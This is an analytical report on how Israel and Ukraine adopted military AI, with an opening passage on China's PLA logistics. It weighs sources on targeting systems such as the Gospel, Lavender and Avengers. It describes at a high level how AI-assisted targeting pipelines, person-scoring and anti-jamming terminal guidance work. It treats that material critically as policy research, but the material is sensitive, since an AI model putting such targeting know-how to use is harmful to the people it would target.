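According to the NZ Herald, the process starts with billions of signals from drones, F-35 jets, underground seismic monitors and intercepted communications. The IDF combines them with databases of phone numbers, social-media profiles, known contacts and internal documents. Separate algorithms search the combined data for particular clues. One image-recognition model looks through thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. Soldiers can also compare years of pictures of the same farmland for tiny changes that suggest a new tunnel. A former officer said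 such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

The Gospel collects the estimates from these algorithms and recommends a target, such as the coordinates of a tunnel or a rocket launcher. An analyst can open the recommendation to see the information behind it. If it passes the analyst's checks, a senior officer adds it to the target bank, and a commander later decides whether to strike.

The Alchemist detects targets visually in real time, according to *Embracing the Organized Mess* (Dolinko and Antebi, 2023), a study of Israel for the Hamburg observatory that also produced the 25-country comparison. That would make it useful against moving targets, whose locations in a target bank soon go out of date. Very little else about the Alchemist is public.

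Three people told the Post that the IDF developed Lavender in 2020 and that it scores each person on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. A person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phones and addresses, or appeared in Hamas files. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 first reported the scoring. Its sources said, according to Fortune (2024), that the scores ran from 1 to 100 and covered almost everyone in Gaza, and that the list of potential targets reached 37,000 names at one point.

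Once the IDF has approved its targets, another program, Fire Factory, helps plan the strikes. According to Egozi's *New AI Division In IDF*, it calculates bomb loads and assigns aircraft and drones. The Mediterranean policy institute IEMed (2025) dates the program's first combat use to the 2021 operation in Gaza.

That operation also exposed a weakness in the Gospel's training. The IDF had kept plenty of records of targets but had thrown away those of candidates that its analysts rejected, so the model had few examples of buildings that resembled targets but weren't. Brumfiel takes this from a report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation with Israel and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the fault. Its vice-president, Blaise Misztal, hoped in 2023 that the IDF had since fixed it.

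### What the IDF says about its tools

The IDF confirms that the Gospel and Lavender exist but disputes much of what journalists have reported about them. In a public statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that the Gospel combines data from separate sources and suggests physical objects for an analyst to investigate. According to the IDF, the analyst must research each suggestion independently, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target. The IDF calls Lavender a database that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups, and says that appearing in it is not enough to make someone a target.

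The two accounts of Lavender conflict. The IDF told the *Guardian* that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", but a score for how likely someone is to be a militant is such a prediction. The officers who described the scores spoke to more than one publication, which makes their account more credible. But they spoke anonymously, partly because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission, and outsiders cannot inspect the software. Officers have also described checking Lavender's output only very briefly, which the IDF says its rules forbid.

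The Gospel is less disputed, and some of the disagreement comes from changes in the IDF's wording. In November 2023 the IDF said the system allowed it to "produce targets for precise attacks". It also described the goal as a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's. In its current statement, the IDF stresses that the tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own". These descriptions are compatible if a person approves every target, but the earlier ones describe a much larger role for the software.

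Sylvia doubted the more ambitious descriptions of the software from the start. To produce a finished target, it would have to weigh the reliability of many kinds of data, combine them with existing records and estimate civilian casualties. Sylvia thought it more likely flagged places of interest, and people then built the targets. This view is close to the IDF's current account.

The Gospel counts as a targeting system whichever account is right, because even if it only selects the next building for an analyst to examine, the analyst is looking for buildings to attack.

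### How many targets the software produced

Israeli officers and researchers have given very different figures for how much AI sped up the search for targets. Dolinko and Antebi report that 200 high-quality targets were found in 12 days in 2021, when finding that many had previously taken almost a year. Kochavi told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the system had produced 100 new targets a day during the same operation, up from 50 a year in Gaza, Business Insider reported. An unnamed former senior officer who helped plan the IDF's digital overhaul gave The Jerusalem Post an even higher figure.

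| Who gave the figure | Output with AI | Output before | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, while in office (JNS) | A year's targets in one or two months | Not given | 6 to 12 times |
| Dolinko and Antebi | 200 in 12 days | About 200 in almost a year | 30 times |
| Mimran (AFCEA) | About 200 in 7 to 10 days | 200 in 300 days | 30 to 43 times |
| Mimran (Brumfiel) | About 200 in 10 to 12 days | 50 to 100 in 300 days | 50 to 120 times |
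| Kochavi, after leaving office (Business Insider) | 100 a day | 50 a year | 730 times |
| Former senior officer (The Jerusalem Post) | 400 on some days | 50 to 100 a year, in 2009 | 1,500 to 2,900 times |

The highest figure compares the best days with a yearly average. Kochavi's two figures differ partly because the lower one covers several fronts and varies by front, while the higher one covers Gaza during a war. Mimran's "before" figure also changes between interviews, which suggests he was giving rough estimates.

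The two figures for 2021 are the hardest to reconcile. At 100 a day, the IDF would have found about 1,100 targets in the 11 days of fighting, more than five times the 200 that Dolinko and Antebi report. Kochavi may have counted everything the directorate found with any help from AI, while Dolinko and Antebi counted only the best targets. Kochavi said that the IDF attacked half of the new targets, which would be about 550, fairly close to the 450 that a commander of Unit 8200 said the IDF hit with the help of data science. The 200 is also uncertain, because Dolinko and Antebi say the air force attacked half of those targets, whereas Brumfiel reports that about 200 of the 1,500 targets the IDF *struck* came from the Gospel.

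All the comparisons probably make the software look better than it was. Intelligence units have more to find during a war, since rocket crews reveal their positions when they fire, and the directorate also had many more people than the old teams. The "target factory" reportedly had a staff of 300 in late 2023. Its size in 2021 is unknown, but if 300 people produced the 200 targets of 2021, each person found only about three to eight times as many targets per day as the 20 officers in Mimran's comparison. This rough estimate suggests that hiring may explain a good part of the increase.

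These figures don't show how many of the targets were correct. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Mimran called AI a game-changer for pace but didn't think it was one for quality.

### The wars since October 2023

The Targeting Directorate had never rehearsed a war as large as the one that followed Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. It entered the war with several thousand targets in Gaza and added about 150 a day, according to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*. By 2 November the IDF had struck more than 12,000 targets. The directorate would have added only about 4,000 by then at that rate, so most of the targets struck must have come from the pre-war bank or from elsewhere. Two people told the Post that the bank ran low and that the IDF used the Gospel to refill it.

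The directorate also began sending target data directly to ground commanders through Pillar of Fire, an app on military smartphones. Early in the war, its technologists wrote another app, Benji, that assigns a bomb, missile or shell to each target. Fire Factory had already automated part of that job for the air force.

The IDF also relied on commercial computing. In July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the IDF's computing centre, told an audience of military and industry staff that the army used Amazon's cloud service and AI tools from Microsoft and Google. Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data* cites a recording obtained by +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Microsoft later restricted some of its services.

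The former senior officer told The Jerusalem Post that 80 per cent of Israeli strikes during the 2024 ground war in Lebanon were "AI-driven". He didn't define the term, which could cover anything from strikes on targets that the software found to strikes on targets that an analyst looked up in a database.

By the 2026 war with Iran, the IDF was describing its target bank as a "target factory". Ran Kochav, a former air-defence commander, argued in Ynetnews' *The bots struck at dawn* that people alone could not keep track of targets across a country the size of Iran. The air-defence system also uses AI to recommend which Israeli civilians to alert and when. It draws on about 60,000 recorded flight paths of missiles and drones fired at Israel since October 2023, together with details such as weather, traffic and school locations. Ynetnews says that warnings came earlier and predicted impact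 points far more precisely than in the first war with Iran eight months before, but it gives no error rates for either war.

### A home for AI in the IDF

For years Israel had no central body in charge of military AI. Dolinko and Antebi called this an "organized mess": units started their own projects, often successfully. By 2023, according to their account, the IDF's computing directorate had an Information and Artificial Intelligence Division. One of the division's projects warned soldiers near Gaza about anti-tank missiles, and another prioritized border-camera videos for human observers on the Syrian front.

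The IDF has since expanded this division by merging AI, data and cloud teams from several other units into it. It also added a unit mostly of reservists from technology companies. According to Egozi, commanders had noticed reservists taking days to solve problems that regular units had struggled with for months. Most of the division's projects are secret, but Ynetnews names two that are not: real-time transcription of radio traffic and rapid identification of fallen soldiers.

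The Defence Ministry opened a research hub for AI and autonomy at the start of 2025, partly because officials hoped autonomous weapons would help in wars that need many soldiers (Greenberg, 2025, *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research*). In September 2026 the IDF announced a new branch for AI and autonomous warfare, which is to oversee robots in the air, on land and at sea (Swan, 2026, *Robotics wars*).

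Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, presented the branch to senior commanders on 2 November, along with two new divisions inside the communications and cyber directorate, one for AI and one for the radio spectrum. The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION* (2026) reports his plan for crewed units to fight alongside uncrewed ones. Zamir warned a month later, in The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir warns how AI 'allows enemies to narrow tech gaps'*, that AI was also helping Israel's enemies to close technology gaps that had taken Israel decades to open.

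### Did AI weaken Israeli intelligence?

Some IDF officers think its enthusiasm for AI helped Hamas surprise Israel on 7 October. Former commanders of Unit 8200 had already met to discuss what they saw as a "religious attitude toward AI" under Sariel. An internal audit found that some language software misunderstood Arabic slang. Reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, and one former senior official doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew.

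Unit 8200 used to let junior analysts go over their bosses' heads and alert senior commanders directly. The most serious criticism is that the focus on technology eroded this practice, according to two former senior military leaders who spoke to the Post. Before the attack, an experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

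Defenders of the technology argue that a small country with powerful enemies needs it. The IDF says that compiling information more effectively makes targeting more accurate. The officer who praised the digital overhaul in The Jerusalem Post accepted, however, that technology can't replace troops' knowledge and experience. The newspaper also reports that the IDF put technology ahead of that knowledge and experience during his last post in the IDF.

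The analyst's story is good evidence that commanders failed to listen, but weaker evidence that AI was the reason. Someone had found the plan, so Israel had enough data and human skill to detect it. Senior officers also dismissed accurate warnings from the soldiers who watched the border. Israel National News' *The quiet revolution in Military Intelligence* (2026) reports that the intelligence directorate now blames institutional overconfidence. That overconfidence could have existed without AI, although a belief that sensors and software were already monitoring Gaza well enough would have strengthened it. The reorganization probably made the failure worse, but the public evidence can't show how much. The former commanders who blame it may also have wanted to defend the older methods that Sariel replaced.

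Sariel announced in September 2024 that he would step down. The reforms that followed put more people into field intelligence, doubling the number of intelligence officers in each battalion and adding specialists in human sources and intercepted signals. But the IDF also continued to pursue automation, and the reforms include new systems to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it.

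### Did Israel skip support work?

Israel's known AI projects for support work came too late to be how it began using military AI. The largest is three logistics centres that the IDF began to establish in 2021, at a cost of NIS 5.5 billion (about €1.4 billion). A civilian contractor is to build them and run them for 20 years. Robots will fetch items from automated warehouses, which should save staff and keep better track of stock. Some of the technology did not yet exist when the IDF announced the plan, and the centres were still unbuilt in the year that the Gospel first helped the air force choose targets.

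The IDF's personnel and computing directorates had also set up an analytics lab by 2021. Its researchers used machine learning to predict which soldiers would extend their service and which might become outstanding commanders, and to design training that would cause fewer injuries. This support work may have started before the logistics centres did. Dolinko and Antebi describe these as research projects and don't say whether personnel officers regularly used the results.

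The Digital Transformation Division, which Kochavi created in 2019, worked on networks, cloud computing and common technical standards that any part of the army could use, but the main reason for this work was combat. Colonel Eli Birenbaum, who headed the division's architecture department, told C4ISRNET that its purpose was to make the IDF more lethal. He thought that combining data from different sensors could increase the IDF's lethality by a factor of 10 to 100. The division is therefore a weaker case for support-first adoption than its work on shared infrastructure suggests.

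Iron Dome, the air-defence system that has intercepted rockets since 2011, would make the claim even weaker if its automation counted as AI from the start. Israel would then have begun with a combat system eight years before the Targeting Directorate existed. Iron Dome is highly autonomous, and in the 2021 operation it intercepted 1,660 rockets with a 90 per cent success rate. Dolinko and Antebi say that it relies on AI but don't say which parts used machine learning or when Israel added them. Like the American Patriot, it may have started with rules that engineers wrote by hand, so 2011 isn't a safe starting date for the kind of AI at issue here.

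Israel's military probably first used AI for intelligence analysis, through Unit 8200's language and data-mining tools in the 2010s. The Post describes the tools' early years as experiments, so it isn't clear when analysts began to rely on them. Targeting soon followed. A targeting centre used AI from 2019, and the military first used the Gospel in combat in 2021. IDF officers described the 2021 operation as the first AI war, while an earlier AI tool for maintenance or payroll could have gone unnoticed. But such a tool would have to date from before 2019 to precede the targeting work, and probably from several years before that to precede the intelligence work.

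Israel keeps its defence budget secret, so it is much harder to tell whether support makes up the largest share of its military AI. The logistics centres cost ten times the NIS 550 million the government first set aside for urgent national AI projects, but much of the spending on the centres is for buildings and their operation rather than AI. Counting projects wouldn't settle the question either, because most of the AI division's work is secret.

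There is also little sign that support work led to combat use. The Gospel grew out of Unit 8200's own data and engineers, and some of the IDF's shared infrastructure also came from intelligence. For example, each command unit kept its own mapping database until the intelligence directorate set up a central one for the entire IDF.

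## How did Ukraine adopt battlefield software in wartime, and where did AI enter it?

Ukrainian soldiers relied on battlefield software for years before any of it contained AI. Volunteers wrote the first programs after Russia's attack in 2014. The best known of these, Delta, started as a digital map of enemy positions, and its developers began adding AI only in 2024. Testing the support-first claim in Ukraine therefore requires separate dates for the software and its AI.

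### From a volunteer group to the whole army

*Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (Bondar, 2024) reports that volunteers from Ukraine's technology industry built 11 systems for situational awareness and battle management between 2014 and 2022. They had no official mandate, but they talked directly to frontline units and built what those units asked for. One group, Army SOS, developed Kropyva in 2014. A gunner enters the coordinates of an enemy position on a tablet, and Kropyva sends them to the nearest available battery with the aim already calculated. By 2024, at least 90 per cent of Ukrainian artillery units had adopted it.

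Delta came from Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who flew drones to gather intelligence. CEPA, a Washington think tank, dates the early system to 2015, while CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* gives 2016. Both could be right, because Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces* reports that some members joined the armed forces in 2016 and developed the initial version in a new army unit, A2724. The army later disbanded the unit, but its work continued in an innovation centre that the defence ministry launched in 2021.

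Officials had a rival system, Dzvin, which promised much the same as Delta. The armed forces formally introduced it in 2022, but bureaucracy and corruption had held it back and few units used it. Military officials told Bondar that Delta had become the de facto standard and that Dzvin was irrelevant.

Delta had its first large test in the defence of Kyiv, after Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Its developers issued more than 30 updates that year. In 2023 the innovation centre formally took over Delta from Aerorozvidka, and by August 2024 the government had adopted it for the whole defence sector, including the National Guard, the border guards and the police.

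On 6 August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, announced an order to deploy Delta at every level of the armed forces as the single source for exchanging data. The order was partly aspirational. Rozouvan noted in *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU* that it was unclear when the armed forces would finish integrating Delta, and that Kropyva was still popular.

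### Did NATO start Delta?

Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, gives a different account of Delta's origin, describing it as a top-down programme that Ukraine developed under NATO sponsorship with the defence ministry's backing. If that is right, Delta began much as Project Maven did, with senior officials choosing a problem and paying for a solution.

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024) credits the Ukrainian innovation centre with developing Delta since 2016, although NATO had reason to claim credit itself. It says that NATO experts shared their knowledge of situational-awareness tools, that the Ukrainian team won a NATO hackathon in 2017, and that the two sides tested whether Delta could exchange data with allied systems. All of this helped Delta develop, but the hackathon took place a year after work began, and the tests do not show that NATO sponsored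 the system.

NATO's account also has a flaw, since the centre it credits with work from 2016 opened only in 2021. NATO was presumably counting the army unit that preceded the centre. Some of the volunteers were in uniform by 2016, so Delta was not purely a civilian project. But CSIS, CEPA and Scroll.media all trace it to Aerorozvidka, and Scroll.media names four of the group's founders and the unit where they worked. Kreps mentions Delta only briefly, as an example of software that changes quickly during a war. The volunteer account is much better supported, and NATO probably contributed mainly by making Delta compatible with allied systems.

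### One sighting, from video to strike

Before flying a mission, such as watching a road behind Russian lines, a Ukrainian drone crew books it in Mission Control, a part of Delta that looks like a spreadsheet. The crew enters the time, place and purpose of the flight. Booking keeps crews from competing for the same radio frequency and warns friendly units not to jam the drone. By CSIS's count, crews planned about 106,000 missions a month this way in 2024.

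The drone's live video goes to Vezha, a platform that a Territorial Defence battalion wrote and the innovation centre later improved. Drone crews, gunners and command posts can watch and discuss the same picture. Someone who spots an armoured vehicle can mark it on the Delta map. The marker shows the type of object, a picture and the name of the source, so an officer in another unit can contact the person who reported it. Illia Malko, a drone intelligence operator, told CEPA that live video lets operators add targets to the map almost immediately.

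Other units now see the vehicle on their phones, tablets or laptops. Some may have set an alert for that area or that type of object. An artillery unit can enter the coordinates in Kropyva, or a strike-drone crew can attack the vehicle. If the first drone is still overhead, it films the strike, and the people watching can judge whether the vehicle is burning, damaged or untouched.

The last step is to record the result. In 2024 Delta's developers were still writing software to manage the whole cycle, from the first sighting to confirmation that the target was destroyed. *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* ("The question is not how to reach 100 per cent autonomy"), an interview published by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua in June 2026, described an army then being built in which AI would be used at every stage, from recognizing a target to assessing the damage.

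People plan the flight, watch the video, identify the vehicle and choose the weapon, and the software passes information between them. None of these steps up to the strike requires AI. In 2024 military personnel added more than 600,000 enemy objects to the map each month. Delta keeps its data on servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles, and frontline units mostly connect through the Starlink satellite network.

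The best outside evidence that this way of working matters comes from Hedgehog, a 2025 exercise in Estonia with more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. Ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought Delta, and the drone forces they worked with eliminated two battalions in a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by CEPA. It is impossible to tell from the exercise how much of the result was due to Delta, the drones, or the Ukrainians' experience of using both in war.

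### Avengers, the recognition software

Delta's developers began adding AI to it in 2024, first to find enemy forces in video and text. The main result is Avengers, which the innovation centre built to scan thousands of video streams from drones and fixed cameras at once and mark enemy equipment. CSIS reports that Avengers can find vehicles hidden in forests and tell decoys from real targets.

Like Maven's software, Avengers had to learn from labelled examples, but Ukraine already had a large store of data. Delta's developers never delete data, and every marker on the map pairs a picture with a soldier's judgement of what it shows. The volunteers built the map so that soldiers could see the enemy, but Bondar points out that data from such systems later became training data for AI.

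That material still needs work before it is good training data for AI. A soldier under fire may mislabel a vehicle, and a picture of a tank in a wood is a poor training example until someone marks where the tank is. In 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence was still developing common rules for the quality and protection of its data and for using the data to train AI, according to its *Defense AI Center “A1”*. The Pentagon's helicopter project had similar trouble with maintenance records.

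In September 2024 the ministry reported that Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, or some 1,700 a day. Around the same time, soldiers were adding about 20,000 objects a day to the map. The AI was therefore detecting less than a tenth as many objects as people were reporting, and the true share was probably lower, because many cameras were pointed at the same front and could detect the same vehicle more than once.

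Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, said in 2025 that the AI in Avengers could identify 70 per cent of enemy targets in a video stream within two seconds. That is fast, and no group of analysts could watch thousands of streams at once. But the figure is only the share of real targets that the AI finds. A program that labelled every tractor as an armoured vehicle could still find 70 per cent of the armoured vehicles while sending crews after tractors. Judging Avengers also requires knowing its false-alarm rate and how well it works in fog, at night and on unfamiliar vehicles. Officials say that a person remains involved in combat decisions.

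Avengers probably began to be used for intelligence analysis and targeting at about the same time, whereas Maven was at first a tool for analysts alone. When Avengers detects a vehicle, the marker on the Delta map may help a brigade commander understand where an attack is coming from, and a drone crew may use the same marker to hit the vehicle a few minutes later.

### Steering drones through jamming

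Jamming can disable a drone by drowning out the satellite signals it uses to find its position, or by cutting the radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. AI can help with each problem in a different way.

When satellite signals fail, software can work out a drone's position by comparing its camera's view of the ground with stored images of the area. Bondar reports that this use of computer vision is useful on both sides of the Russian border, where satellite navigation is unreliable. Ukraine's military intelligence agency sends partly autonomous drones deep into Russia. Officials told CSIS that AI plays an important role in those strikes, although the government has not disclosed everything the AI does.

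The radio link often fails near the end of an attack, when the drone flies low and close to enemy jammers. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen while the link still works. The software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, so the drone can finish the attack without the pilot. This is easier than what Avengers does, because the pilot has already identified the object. The software can still lose a target behind smoke or drift onto something that looks similar.

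It is hard to say when either kind of guidance came into regular use. In November 2024, Bondar found that many AI systems were being tested at the front but that full deployment was limited. Most of the company representatives and brigade commanders CSIS interviewed expected semi-autonomous drones within a year or two, with a person only confirming the strike. In June 2026, Hunder reported in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* that AI was already flying drones at targets but that pilots still flew most of them. The change seems to have come more slowly than the interviewees expected.

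In 2024, Ukraine's Ministry of Strategic Industries signed a memorandum with Helsing, a German defence company, to put AI into Ukrainian-made drones. Meanwhile, the innovation centre planned to install Avengers directly on drones. Two years later, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Artificial intelligence in warfare* still listed drones that can operate under jamming and without satellite navigation among the first priorities, so the problem had evidently not been solved.

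### Two thousand targets a day

The most widely repeated figure about Delta, that it helps Ukrainian forces destroy more than 2,000 targets a day, comes from Shmyhal's announcement in August 2025. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* makes the slightly weaker claim that the system "supports targeting" more than 2,000 enemy assets daily, and gives a yearly total of more than half a million verified targets "neutralized or damaged". According to Scroll.media, the yearly total covers only strike drones.

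The two numbers don't quite match, because 2,000 a day would come to 730,000 a year, not half a million. The daily rate may have risen by the time Shmyhal spoke, or the ministry may have been able to verify only some of the hits. The yearly figure is also a minimum, so the real gap may be smaller.

The figure gives a fair idea of how much of the fighting passes through Delta. It is a poor measure of what Delta adds, since drone crews would have hit many of the same targets with another map, or a radio and a list of coordinates. The ministry's announcement also doesn't define a target, so a damaged dugout may count as much as a destroyed air-defence launcher. The figure can't be credited to AI either, because the ministry mentions automatic detection as an addition to the system but doesn't say how many strikes began with an AI detection.

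### Ordering leave, boots and drones by app

Ukraine also moved much of its support work onto computers during the war. CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital* describes three of the digital tools involved, drawing on interviews with the armed forces, the defence ministry and its procurement agency.

Army+ is a phone app for personnel requests such as leave or a transfer to another unit. Before it existed, a soldier had to print a request and get it to the right office, sometimes more than 100 kilometres from the front. Writing one took 100 minutes on average, and the armed forces produced nearly 20 million a year at the peak. If both figures are right, soldiers spent about 33 million hours a year writing requests, the full working time of some 17,000 people. They can now choose from 42 standard forms and sign electronically, and a commander can approve up to 40 requests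 at once.

DOT-Chain handles orders for nonlethal supplies. The ministry told CSIS that the system had made deliveries four times faster and eliminated more than 30,000 documents a week. In July 2025 the procurement agency began a trial of DOT-Chain Defence, which applies the same approach to weapons. The trial gave 12 brigades UAH 1 billion, about $24 million, to spend on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using live video from the drone.

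DOT-Chain Defence works much like an online shop. The agency signs an open contract with a manufacturer that sets a maximum quantity but doesn't commit the state to buying it. The manufacturer's drones then appear in a catalogue, and a brigade orders the ones it wants. The agency adds an agreement for that number, the manufacturer delivers straight to the brigade, and the agency pays once the brigade has accepted the drones. Urgent orders can arrive within a few weeks, while ordinary procurement often takes months.

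The three tools all do support work, but CSIS describes forms, catalogues and electronic signatures, and no AI in any of them. Support tools that use AI came later. In June 2026, Hunder reported that the ministry was developing an AI system for recruitment and personnel. That September, a new AI centre in the ministry was testing SPECTR, which analyses battlefield data, forecasts Russian manoeuvres and automates some headquarters tasks, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*.

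| Date | Tool | Kind of work | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Kropyva | Aiming artillery | No |
| 2015–16 | Delta's map | Situational awareness | No |
| 2024 | Avengers | Intelligence analysis and targeting | Yes |
| By 2024 | DOT-Chain | Ordering nonlethal supplies | None described |
| By 2025 | Army+ | Personnel requests | None described |
| July 2025 | DOT-Chain Defence | Ordering drones | None described |
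| June 2026 | Recruitment and personnel system | Administration | Yes, in development |
| September 2026 | SPECTR | Forecasting and headquarters tasks | Yes, in testing |

Going by these dates, Ukraine probably began using military AI for intelligence analysis, but targeting followed so closely that public sources don't show which came first. It did not begin with support work, whether one counts all software or only AI. If the analytical tools Palantir supplied after the 2022 invasion included AI from the start, intelligence analysis may have come first by a clearer margin. The main uncertainty is that Bondar lists training simulations and mine clearance among the six main uses of military AI after the invasion but doesn't say when each began, so a training tool could have been in regular use before Avengers.

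Bondar's report describes AI in Ukraine as "overwhelmingly geared toward supportive functions". "Supportive" here means that AI informs people without replacing them. Software that finds a tank for a drone crew is supportive in this sense, even though it is used for targeting.

The evidence that support work leads to combat use is stronger in Ukraine than in the United States or Israel. A system for ordering nonlethal supplies became the model for one that supplies brigades with attack drones. In surveys on Army+, soldiers complained about secure messaging in Delta, and the innovation centre improved it. Support work clearly helped combat in both cases, but it did not contribute AI. The data for Avengers came from drones, cameras and the map.

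### Speed against standardization

Ukraine's government gave nearly 700 military units their own procurement budgets because the central system was too slow for the war. Technology executives told Bondar that Russian forces used to need a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation, but by 2024 sometimes needed only two or three days. A drone that arrives after months of paperwork may use frequencies that the Russians already know how to jam. A unit that buys directly from a manufacturer gets its drones sooner and can call the engineers when something fails.

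By 2025, the public version of a government-backed marketplace offered more than 550 types of unmanned system. Frontline units had no time to compare hundreds of manufacturers, and many stayed with the suppliers they knew. The ministry lost track of which products worked and struggled to place orders large enough for mass production. Many of the systems in use also don't connect to Delta, so their operators can't automatically share what they see with everyone else. This probably holds back the AI too, because video that never reaches a common system is hard to use for training.

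Kreps also sees a risk that soldiers get less practice with a system before they depend on it, especially in bad conditions such as heavy jamming. Informal tools can also leak information. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated through the messaging app Telegram because it was convenient, until the government banned it from state-issued devices in September 2024 over fears that Russia could exploit it.

The ministry has responded by standardizing contracts and data exchange while letting units choose their equipment. DOT-Chain Defence covers purchasing, and the 2025 order on Delta covers data exchange. This approach seems better than imposing a single product from above, which is roughly what officials tried with Dzvin. Even with the minister's order, though, it depends on manufacturers and units doing the work to connect their systems.

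### The missing strategy and what changed by late 2026

In November 2024 Bondar found that Ukraine had no long-term strategy for military AI. Bondar attributed this to limited management capacity across government and political leaders' inexperience with the complexities of war. Agencies concentrated on immediate tactical problems and competed with each other for resources. Small companies worked separately on similar products, and the country was short of computing power and of AI specialists who could work on classified projects.

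It's debatable how much harm this did at first. The number of private companies working on military AI grew from about two dozen in early 2022 to more than a thousand in 2024, and Delta succeeded without a national plan. Volunteers and start-ups are good at solving problems soldiers can describe to them. They are less able to pay for large computing centres or persuade hundreds of units to record data in the same way, and AI needs both.

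The main change came in March 2026, when Ukraine's Ministry of Defence founded Defense AI Center A1. *Ministry of Defence launches first AI center of excellence* presents it as the first in a series of centres for military technology, with support from the British government. Its first priority is AI for the battlefield, such as predicting enemy actions and developing autonomous systems. AI for procurement, financial audits and recruitment comes second, the reverse of what one would expect if AI entered support work first.

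Danylo Tsvok, who heads A1, previously oversaw Ukraine's national AI development strategy to 2030. He told Hunder the goal was a single operating system that would recommend decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command. Ukraine had also created the Brave1 Dataroom, which lets allied countries train their software on Ukrainian battlefield data.

Ukraine now has an office in charge of military AI and a stated goal, which it lacked in 2024. It does not yet have a long-term strategy, which would also need budgets, deadlines and a way to settle disputes between agencies. Frequent changes of defence minister make such a strategy harder to sustain. Shmyhal was defence minister in August 2025, Fedorov held the post when A1 opened, and Evgeniy Khmara held it by November 2026. Fedorov had put AI at the centre of the ministry's plans, and it is too early to tell whether Khmara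 will do the same.

Delta is also about to spread beyond Ukraine. In November 2026 Serhii Zahriichuk, the innovation centre's chief technology officer, said that several countries were on a waiting list for it (Allison, 2026, *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*). Ukraine plans to share the source code so that partners can add their own features and receive Ukrainian updates. Days later, Khmara and the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, signed a letter of intent for Germany to become the first country to get access. Germany will not receive Ukrainian combat data, and the two governments still have to agree on the technical and legal terms (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026, *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA*). Zahriichuk expects the first foreign users to test Delta before they rely on it in operations.

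## What is China's military doing with AI in logistics?

China's official military media write a lot about AI in logistics, but most of the systems they describe run on barcodes, sensors and databases, and the AI is often still only planned. This makes China a weaker case for the support-first claim than it first appears, even though the amount of coverage makes it look like the best case among the four countries. Logistics is also closer to combat in China's plans than the word "support" suggests, since an invasion of Taiwan would depend on moving supplies across the sea under fire.

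### What intelligentization means

Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, describe modernization in three stages. Mechanization gave the army engines and armour, informatization connects sensors, computers and weapons through networks, and intelligentization adds AI. The PLA is working on all three at once. A single warehouse can contain forklifts, a stock database and a forecasting model, and a reporter may call the whole warehouse intelligent even if only the forecasting model uses AI.

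China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wants AI mainly for combat. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers. It found that the PLA wants AI to improve its kill chains, the steps from finding a target to hitting it. It also found that logistics appears frequently in official coverage. Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission, China's top military command, told a Politburo session in July 2026 that the armed forces should "gradually build an intelligent military system". He also called combat capability the test of modernization, Varma reported in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (2026).

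Some PLA plans put logistics and weapons on the same network. In August 2026 the military's newspaper, the PLA Daily, interviewed Yin Hao, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, about the communications network he expects future forces to use. According to *战场一张网 万物可“智联”* ("One battlefield network, everything intelligently connected"; 李, 刘 and 贾, 2026), the network would serve sensing, command, strikes and logistics together. Logistics would therefore not be a separate, safer place to try out AI in such a system.

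The PLA has long wanted "precision logistics", a goal that is older than its enthusiasm for AI. Supplies should arrive where and when a unit needs them, with as little waste as possible. *Modernization of PLA Logistics* (McCauley, 2018) compares this to commercial firms' just-in-time deliveries. It requires software that tracks what each unit has and how quickly the unit is using it up. The software doesn't have to learn from data, and a table of normal consumption rates may be good enough.

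### The Joint Logistics Support Force

China's leaders first discussed a common supply system for all the services in 1952, and the PLA tried several versions without much success. *Handling Logistics in a Reformed PLA* (Luce and Richter, 2019) describes a more successful trial in the Jinan military region from 2004 to 2006. A joint headquarters made supply faster and more efficient, but it couldn't distribute stocks in time because its poor information systems didn't show where they were. Much of the logistics technology that Chinese media now call "smart" addresses this problem.

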